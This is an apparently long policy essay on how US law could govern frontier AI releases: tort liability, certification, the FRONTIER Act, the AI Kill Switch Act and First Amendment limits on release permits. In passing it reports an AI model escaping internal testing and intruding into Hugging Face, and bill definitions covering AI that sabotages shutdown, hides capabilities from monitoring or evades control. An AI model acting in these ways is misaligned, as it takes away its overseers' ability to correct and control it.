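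TechNet, a technology trade association, objects that every state is writing its own rules. Its letter on SB 813 pointed to a separate proposal for independent AI verification in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers could face several incompatible sets of "best practices". Conflicting rules would be a serious burden, but if the rules only overlap, a developer can follow the strictest version everywhere. Illinois's law largely copies California's, apart from its yearly audit, so a company that prepares for Illinois's law has also done most of what California's requires.

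Congress could remove the remaining duplication by passing one national law, which Ball would prefer. But a federal reporting law would not necessarily make lawsuits uniform. Ball points out that tort law varies considerably from state to state. This weakens Gabriel Weil's argument that liability avoids a patchwork, because a developer would still have to estimate what it might owe under 50 sets of rules.

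### Open weights and foreign rivals

Liability is a particular problem for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, and the developer usually can't see what people do with it. A company that runs its model as an online service can monitor requests and close accounts. Ball concludes that any liability regime would in practice become strict liability for open-weight developers, because a plaintiff could always point to precautions that a closed developer could have taken.

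This objection probably overstates the legal risk, since negligence law requires reasonable care, not every possible precaution. A court could find it reasonable to publish the weights of a weak model but unreasonable to publish those of a model that helps people make biological weapons. Losing control of a dangerous model is a real drawback of publishing it, and a liability rule that ignored this would favour open developers over closed ones.

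The objection still has considerable force for open-weight models, because their developers collect so little of the benefit they create. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that cheap, local models may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices from phishing and other attacks. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from those uses, so van der Merwe and colleagues' worry that liability can deter beneficial releases is especially serious here. Supporters of liability have a weaker reply to this objection than to any other about innovation.

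Ball's remaining worry is competition with China. "In AI development, every month matters", he writes, and he fears that one bad court ruling could delay American companies by much more than a month. The American lead is small enough to make this worry plausible. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Stout, even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best publicly available models of early 2026. If the American lead is six months, a one-month delay uses up a sixth of it.

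But a delay at home doesn't always help rivals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, using a platform designed to evade detection. If so, Moonshot could not have done this until Anthropic made Fable available. Anthropic has also said that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A duty to secure their services better might protect American developers' lead, even if it took some time to meet.

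Rivals would keep doing research while an American developer waited, and they may be harder to sue. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. He thinks that if someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. Careful rules on causation would reduce this problem, but a victim would still have more to gain from suing a rich American company than a foreign startup.

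### Why Ball thinks lawsuits are worse than regulation

Ball thinks liability may be more disruptive than regulation, though its supporters often present it as the lighter alternative. Judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would set the first substantive standards in whichever cases happened to reach trial. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, so a developer can't easily predict what an accident will cost.

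Ball also relies on the history of American tort law. In the mid-twentieth century, courts made it much easier to sue the makers of products. By the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and many others were struggling to buy insurance, which he attributes to uncertainty about liability. He adds that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. The federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85% to victims. He accepts that later reforms made the system more predictable, and that case-by-case law has the advantage of responding to harms that have actually happened. A later section covers whether liability has in fact held back products.

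Ball's main objection is to holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for crimes people commit with electricity. He thinks AI will be at least as fundamental as either service. He imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and starts selling the water. Making the seller pay for everything anyone later did with that intelligence would soon end the business.

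The spring example is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a careful seller would owe nothing under negligence. The phone comparison is also imperfect, because a phone company doesn't normally listen to calls. An AI developer that runs its own service can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious accounts. Stout argues that companies providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, because they can see payments, account creation and patterns of queries. He is writing mainly about the theft of model capabilities, but the same information would help a developer spot a customer planning a cyberattack.

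In a discussion on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, one commenter argued that somebody has to bear the loss when a careless developer injures a stranger. Leaving it with the stranger is also a policy choice, and the stranger could have done much less than the developer to prevent the injury. The commenter added that high legal costs don't justify that choice, because they hurt victims too and the better answer is to make courts cheaper. Ball replied that safety advocates focus too much on harms to third parties, and that random judges and juries should not decide such technical questions. His reply explains why he distrusts courts, but not why the injured stranger should bear the loss.

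### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

Ball's remedy is to offer developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for meeting audited safety standards. A government commission would license several private organisations to set the standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which organisation to use. A certified developer would be protected from all tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, including a model that escaped during internal testing, so the protection would not have covered OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face.

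Certification would be optional, so developers would not need it to release a model. Ball hopes that competition between the private organisations would keep costs down and encourage better testing methods. To stop developers from simply choosing the most lenient organisation, the commission could revoke the licence of any organisation that had been negligent, and every developer that organisation had certified would then lose protection.

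Stripping several major developers of protection because their auditor had failed with one of them might be too severe a penalty to use, since the auditor's other clients might have done nothing wrong. Ball calls it a blunt instrument. He also suggests weaker forms of protection. It could apply only to harms below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

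### What California kept of the trade

SB 813 began as a broader version of the same exchange. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, and would have protected both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presented this as a voluntary process that would make the law more predictable without relying on litigation.

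The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysis described how far the defence would limit victims' ability to sue. Suppose a company bought certified software for its self-driving cars, noticed serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The committee's staff also feared that certified developers would stop looking for new dangers, and that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. They noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

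The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The amendment also made clear that organisations would certify particular models and applications, not companies. This could have affected release dates, because a developer that wanted protection from the first day would have had to get each new model certified before release.

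By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) summary shows. Industry groups had not fought to keep it. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity, partly because they found its criteria unclear and thought it excluded the industry's expertise. TechNet then complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives" for developers to take part.

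Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one to build or release a model, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

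The final law, SB 813, kept the approved private auditors from Ball's proposal but dropped the protection from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This changes little, because courts already consider industry standards in negligence cases. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, made that point when they opposed the original protection. The law is therefore unlikely to delay any release, but it also gives developers little legal reason to seek an audit.

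### Other proposals to limit liability

Some bills would give developers legal protection in return for publishing information, without requiring an outside audit. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many civil suits over mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work, if the developers published specified information about their models. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

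Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, the audit bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026.

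A liability shield in return for reports is a better deal for developers than Ball's proposal, because nobody outside the company has to confirm that its safeguards work. Publishing the reports would rarely delay a release. But unless the developer's conduct was reckless, the shield would remove much of its financial reason to hold back a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

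## The case for a government power to stop a release

People who want the government to be able to stop a release start with harms that no developer could pay for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in AP's report that AI companies themselves think superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence, could well end human life. He compares building it to Russian roulette. Damages can't deter a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, and they deter poorly when the harm would exceed what the company could pay. Gabriel Weil's remedy, punitive damages after near misses, works only if a near miss comes before the disaster and someone notices it.

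On this view, delaying a release can be beneficial. The first organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos could start fixing their software before the model reached the general public, including attackers. More broadly, 64% of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

The case for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models, because an order that comes after publication can't recall the copies people have already made. If a model runs as an online service, a power to shut it down after release would prevent much of the same harm. But before the shutdown, the model may already have given someone instructions for a weapon or broken into another company's systems.

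How much a block achieves also depends on who else has a similar model. Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a foreign rival will publish an equally capable one in six months. Blocking the first release would only postpone the danger, by at most six months, unless someone used that time to reduce it. Governments could, for example, make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders.

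### Why a careful company might still release early

Competition can push developers to release models before they would like to. Suppose two developers must each choose between releasing a model now and spending another month on safety testing. If they release at the same time, they earn $5 billion each. If one releases first, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. The extra month of testing costs $1 billion. Each untested release also risks an accident that would damage trust in both companies, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion to each. The first company's profit then depends on both choices:

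| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $4 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Company releases now | $6.5 billion | $2 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by releasing now. Both companies therefore release now and earn $2 billion each, although they would have earned $4 billion each if both had waited. A company in this position can refuse to wait alone and still sincerely ask for a law that makes everyone wait. The companies could agree privately to hold back their products, but that may break antitrust law.

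But the example doesn't show that a veto is necessary. If each developer also expected to pay outsiders $3 billion in damages for an untested release, waiting would be more profitable whatever the rival did. Competition is therefore a reason for a veto only where damages fail for some other reason, most obviously because the company couldn't pay them.

### What developers have asked for

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that commercial competition would keep intensifying and make it harder for companies to focus on the risk of AI systems acting against human wishes. He thought legislation was the only solution. Lockwood, in notes on the essay, agrees that companies have little financial incentive to slow down for safety.

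In the same essay, Amodei rejected stopping AI or even slowing it substantially. He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones slowed down, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. One reply is that governments could verify and enforce a mutual slowdown if they wanted it enough, though at present they may not.

By June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any frontier model that fell short of high safety standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described political institutions as slow and called for frontier models to be tested and audited, as airplanes are.

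Supporters of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also want AI to develop more slowly than it otherwise might. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post backing the letter, raises the concern that competition and debt are driving the two leading companies forward faster than society can adapt. Supporters distinguish pacing from pausing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, but want to avoid a far more extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with a car travelling at 65 miles an hour, in which pausing means braking and pacing means not attaching a giant rocket engine.

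In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and that xAI's head, Elon Musk, posted "Dario is right". Evaluators inside a company can warn its managers but can't overrule them, and none of the three steps by itself gives a government the power to stop a release. AP noted that many AI leaders saw a crucial role for governments, but that nobody knew how much oversight the companies would accept.

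These statements are good evidence that executives feel pressure to move quickly, but weaker evidence that a veto would help. A leading company gains if the law holds back those behind it, and some readers dismissed the June essay as an attempt at regulatory capture, the use of regulation to shut out competitors. The terms a company is willing to put in a bill are stronger evidence. The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated would give the government much less power than the comparison with airplanes suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, whereas under the bill a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

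### What drug approval has cost and prevented

Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei wants stricter review of frontier models but faster review of the science that AI makes possible. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, approval may become the bottleneck. Economists have studied drug approval for more than fifty years, and their findings are the main evidence on the drawbacks of making companies get permission before they release a product.

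Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected on safety grounds. In 1962 Congress effectively replaced this blocking power with a permit system by requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the result in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to relate the number of genuinely new drugs each year to the size of the market, then projected that relationship forward. The projection stayed at around 40 new drugs a year, but companies introduced about 16. He estimated from drug sales that patients had lost far more by missing useful drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones. He compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on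 consumers' drug spending.

Peltzman had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in the 1960s could have caused part of the fall. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed this by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the American law evidently reduced research productivity, although it still fell twice as far in the United States.

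Other researchers looked for a "drug lag", the extra time that patients wait for a drug already on sale abroad. William Wardell compared Britain and the United States over the decade from 1962 and found nearly four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. This suggests the American system kept out or delayed many drugs, but a count doesn't show how many of them patients needed.

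The lag later shrank and then reversed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 at its European counterpart. A permit system can evidently work much faster with enough staff and a deadline.

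Faster review carries its own risks, which Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh against its benefits in 2008. They estimated that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 reform had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit for the harm was about 56,000 years, which counted all the harm from drugs that were submitted under the reform and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The same year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, reviewers made worse decisions under time pressure, but on Philipson's figures faster review still saved more years of life than it lost.

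Defenders of approval point to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. The United States recorded 17 cases, largely because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence until it withdrew its application in 1962. She was working under the 1938 law, which let a drug go on sale unless the FDA objected. The most famous success of American drug regulation therefore came from a power to object, before the stricter system whose cost Peltzman measured. It was a narrow success, because a less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug onto the market by doing nothing.

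Approval may also help companies sell good products. The legal scholar Ariel Katz argued in 2007 that patients who can't tell good medicines from bad ones may distrust both, so a credible regulator makes new drugs more valuable. The same could be true of AI in hospitals or banks. This benefit is harder to measure than a fall in the number of new drugs. It also supports certification more than a veto, because buyers could look for the certificate themselves.

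The drug studies are a serious warning about requiring permits for AI models. Much of the burden after 1962 came from years of trials to prove that drugs worked, and no leading AI bill would require comparable trials. But a delay of a few months matters more for a model that rivals will overtake within a year than for a drug with many years of patent protection. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because people will blame them for approving a product that kills someone, while nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a product had come out sooner. The studies are less relevant to an emergency power, under which a developer can release its model unless officials act.

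### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* adds a government power to stop a release alongside the bill's reporting duties. Under those duties, a developer has to publish a report on a new model before or at release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is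 "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster might be a year away. A court might read it more narrowly.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order at that hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

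No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer could lose 45 days without a judge considering whether its model was dangerous, and no judge would ever consider it if the Secretary then dropped the matter. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The First Amendment may require faster review.

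The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to hold back a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would forbid some informal pressure of the kind that officials applied in 2026, though an official might avoid the restriction by giving a different reason for the pressure.

An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights would not normally be bound, so an order against an open-weight model would have to come before publication to have much effect.

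On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, but the bill text had not been released by the end of the month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revision would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, whereas the July text would override many of them. The change could affect release dates. The July text would stop states from requiring developers to obtain certification for catastrophic risks before release. Such a state law might survive under the revision, and developers would then have to comply with it whatever the Commerce Secretary did.

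### Shutdown after an incident

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could act, through the head of its cybersecurity agency, only after an incident outside testing. Incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage that its developer or operator did not intend. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, presents the bill as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

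The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown order would have no expiry date.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and the intrusion began during a structured test. It also points out that the bill covers systems offered to other people, and the intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that an intrusion into another company's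 computers is no longer part of a test, but Congress could settle the point more reliably by changing the text.

The bill could also restrict open-weight releases indirectly. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and a company can't shut down copies of weights it has published. Homeland Security would have to decide in its rules whether the duty extends to those copies.

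### Proposals in the Senate and from Anthropic

The Senate draft with a duty of care is less definite. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September. According to Stan, companies would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. If those tests had to finish before release, the bill could delay even models that nobody tried to block.

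According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards, and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. The government would learn from these reports that it might need to act, but the reporting duty itself would not stop a release.

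Anthropic's draft bill sets harm thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act but leaves the decision to halt a model to a judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, by asking a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finding it.

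The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in whether a model can be released before a dispute over it is settled. The FRONTIER Act keeps the model off the market unless the order ends or the developer gets it lifted, while Anthropic's draft lets the release go ahead unless the government wins in court first. The draft better protects the developer from a mistaken or politically motivated official, but the public depends on officials preparing a case and a judge understanding it in time.

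A few members of Congress want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

### One model under each proposal

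Suppose a company earned $8 billion and spent $20 billion on AI over the past three years. It has used more than 10^26 operations to train a new model and plans to release it on March 1, which is day 0. Its reports and registrations are up to date, and any new agency rules are already in force. In one version, nobody finds a serious danger. In the other, an outside evaluator warns the Commerce Department the day before release that the model could help a small group make a biological weapon capable of killing thousands of people, but the company disagrees.

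| Proposal | Who could stop the model | Release with no warning | Release after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Day 0 | Day 37 after a provisional order, day 120 after a final order, later if renewed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to a court challenge | Day 0 unless testing must finish first | Depends on terms not yet settled |
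| Cantwell's reporting duty | Nobody | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Day 0 | Day 0 unless the judge acts first |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban and pause | After the new agency exists; never if the model counts as superintelligence | The same |

Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary serves a provisional order on the morning of day 0 and the company requests a hearing immediately, the Secretary has until day 30 to decide. If no final order follows, the provisional order ends seven days later, on day 37. If the company never requests a hearing, the provisional order ends on day 45. A final order issued on day 30 would last until day 120, and one full renewal would extend it to day 210.

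The company could shorten the delay by fixing the problem. If it added a convincing safeguard on day 5 and applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer by day 19. It might also release a version that refused questions about biology, since the Secretary could restrict particular uses without blocking the whole model.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could release the model despite the warning because no incident had occurred. Even if the model caused an incident three weeks later, Homeland Security might lack power over it, because a new model can't meet the bill's test of $500 million in revenue the year before. The department must update the definitions by rule and could perhaps close this gap that way, for instance by counting a company's successive models as one technology.

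The evaluator in this example gave its warning quickly. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, it could have reached its conclusion the day before release, reported on day 2 and still met the 72-hour limit. Officials could then try to have the model suspended if it ran as an online service, but if the company had published the weights, officials would be too late to prevent the harm that most clearly justifies a power to stop releases.

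Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to notify the government and their evaluators a fixed time before publishing weights, say 14 days. If the notice period ran alongside final testing, a model that raised no concerns could still be released on its planned date.

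## Whether a release permit is an unconstitutional prior restraint

American courts apply the First Amendment most strictly to rules that stop speech before anyone can hear it. If releasing an AI model is speech, a permit requirement is such a rule, and even a short wait for approval needs a strong justification. If release isn't speech, Congress can require approval for models much as it does for drugs and aircraft. The Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing a model is speech, so lawyers argue from cases about newspapers, cinemas and encryption software.

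### Court orders against a publication

Courts almost never let the government stop a particular publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state judge had used a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers to close a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel, but the state couldn't block the next issue. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

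In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats this phrase as the test for orders blocking publication, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion. A judge had halted the newspaper's series on June 15 and the Supreme Court ruled on June 30, so an order later found unconstitutional delayed publication by about two weeks.

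The government did win in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), which concerned a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin applied Stewart's test and barred the article, reasoning that people killed in a nuclear war could not exercise freedom of speech. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule on the order. An order against one AI developer would likewise become pointless once another developer had published the weights of a similar model.

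Mark and Scher doubt that the government could meet Stewart's test if it tried to keep AI research secret. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody has shown that AI can cause comparable destruction. They wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but an intrusion into a company's computers is far less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished prior restraint from punishment. A jury had convicted the owner of a chain of adult bookshops of racketeering because he sold obscene material, and the government confiscated the whole business, including stock that nobody had found obscene. He argued that this was a prior restraint because it stopped him from selling lawful books and films. The Court disagreed because he could open another shop without asking anyone's permission. A release permit,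 unlike a damages award, requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. By the Court's reasoning, a damages award would not be a prior restraint even if it bankrupted the developer, though it might raise other free-speech problems, which the next section covers.

### When the government can require a permit for speech

The Supreme Court allows some permits for speech but limits how officials can run them. Its leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), began when a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded the board would have approved the film. The Court overturned the conviction because the censors could hold up a film for too long without involving a judge. It ruled that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. In court,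 the censor has to prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film, and the judge has to decide promptly. The Court worried that people whose job is to censor will be less sensitive to free speech than judges are. Officials whose job is to prevent AI disasters might have a similar bias.

A permit law also needs clear standards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property, without setting standards for refusals. The Court struck this down because a mayor with such broad discretion could punish critical newspapers without admitting it. The newspaper didn't have to apply and be turned down before suing. If releasing a model is speech, an AI developer could probably also challenge a vague permit law without first applying for a permit.

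*FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990) concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses. Dallas had set no deadline for the inspections a business had to pass, so officials could keep it closed by not inspecting it. The Court ruled against the city, but the justices disagreed about whether the city should have to go to court and prove its case. Three thought it should not, partly because an applicant whose livelihood depends on a licence has a strong incentive to sue. An AI company with billions of dollars of revenue at stake would have at least as strong an incentive.

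Permit requirements face looser constitutional limits when they are content-neutral, meaning they apply whatever the message is. Chicago required a permit for any event in its parks with more than 50 people. Organisers of rallies for legalising marijuana challenged the rule, and in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Court upheld it unanimously. Officials had to decide within 28 days and could refuse only for listed reasons, such as a clash with another event. The Court said that a content-neutral rule like this one doesn't need the *Freedman* procedures. Mark and Scher conclude that procedural safeguards are then unnecessary, but this slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court still required standards definite enough for judges to check whether officials had followed them.

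A permit for speech therefore needs clear standards and effective judicial review. If officials judge the content of the speech, they must also decide by a short deadline, and a court must rule promptly. Where *Freedman* applies in full, the government must file the lawsuit and prove its case.

Whether an AI permit judges content depends on what the agency tests. If the agency runs a model as an agent and refuses a permit because the model breaks out of the test computer, the decision depends on what the system does. Refusing a permit because the model wrote instructions for making a virus more deadly would instead depend on the content of the text. Mark and Scher expect a realistic permit law to involve both kinds of test, and advise legislators to prepare for a court that treats the whole law as content-based.

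Mark and Scher also consider the objection that any safety test indirectly changes what a model says. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure computer code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Retraining a model to pass a government test might similarly change its answers on other subjects. Mark and Scher reply that the test's purpose is to prevent catastrophic misuse, and that a better understanding of language models could probably reduce the side effects. Courts have tended to consider a law's aim. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), a federal appeals court accepted that a copyright law might make it harder for a security researcher to express himself in code, but noted that the law wasn't aimed at that expression.

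The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders are easier to defend under *Thomas* than under *Freedman*, because the Commerce Secretary could issue one without going to court and the developer would have to bring any constitutional challenge. The entire Pentagon Papers litigation, including the Supreme Court's decision, took only about two weeks. If a court decided that an order was based on the content of a model's speech, the procedure would probably be too slow and too favourable to the government. Anthropic's draft bill is safer because Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything.

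These safeguards also limit how long a permit can delay a release. Suppose a law gives the agency 30 days to object and treats silence as approval. If the agency objects, the government has five days to go to court, and the judge then has 15 days to rule. A developer that applies 30 days before its planned release loses no time if the agency doesn't object, and waits at most 20 days past the planned date for a ruling if it does.

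### What courts have decided about software

The closest precedent to a release permit is the export licence the United States once required for encryption software. In the early 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. According to the news outlet SAN, he first had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. The State Department refused to let him publish either the program or his academic paper about it, and he sued.

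A district judge ruled in 1996 that Snuffle's source code, the form in which people write and read programs, was speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, likening a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. It held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint without adequate safeguards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. This is the closest any American appeals court has come to striking down something like an AI release permit.

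But the panel's opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. SAN reports that the case later ended on a technicality. The opinion was also narrower than the slogan "code is speech". Mark and Scher read it as ruling that object code, the machine-readable instructions produced from source code, is not speech, but Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reports more accurately that the panel declined to decide whether it is. The difference matters because many lawyers compare model weights with object code.

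Later courts agreed that source code can be speech, but they paid more attention to what a program does. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should consider the code's function when deciding whether the government can regulate it. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the export rules had changed, and never ruled on whether the licence requirement was valid.

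In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an injunction that film studios had obtained under a copyright law against a hacker magazine, which had published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly expressive, but upheld the injunction because the law targeted what the program did. A court order forbidding the publication of code can therefore be constitutional even when the code is speech.

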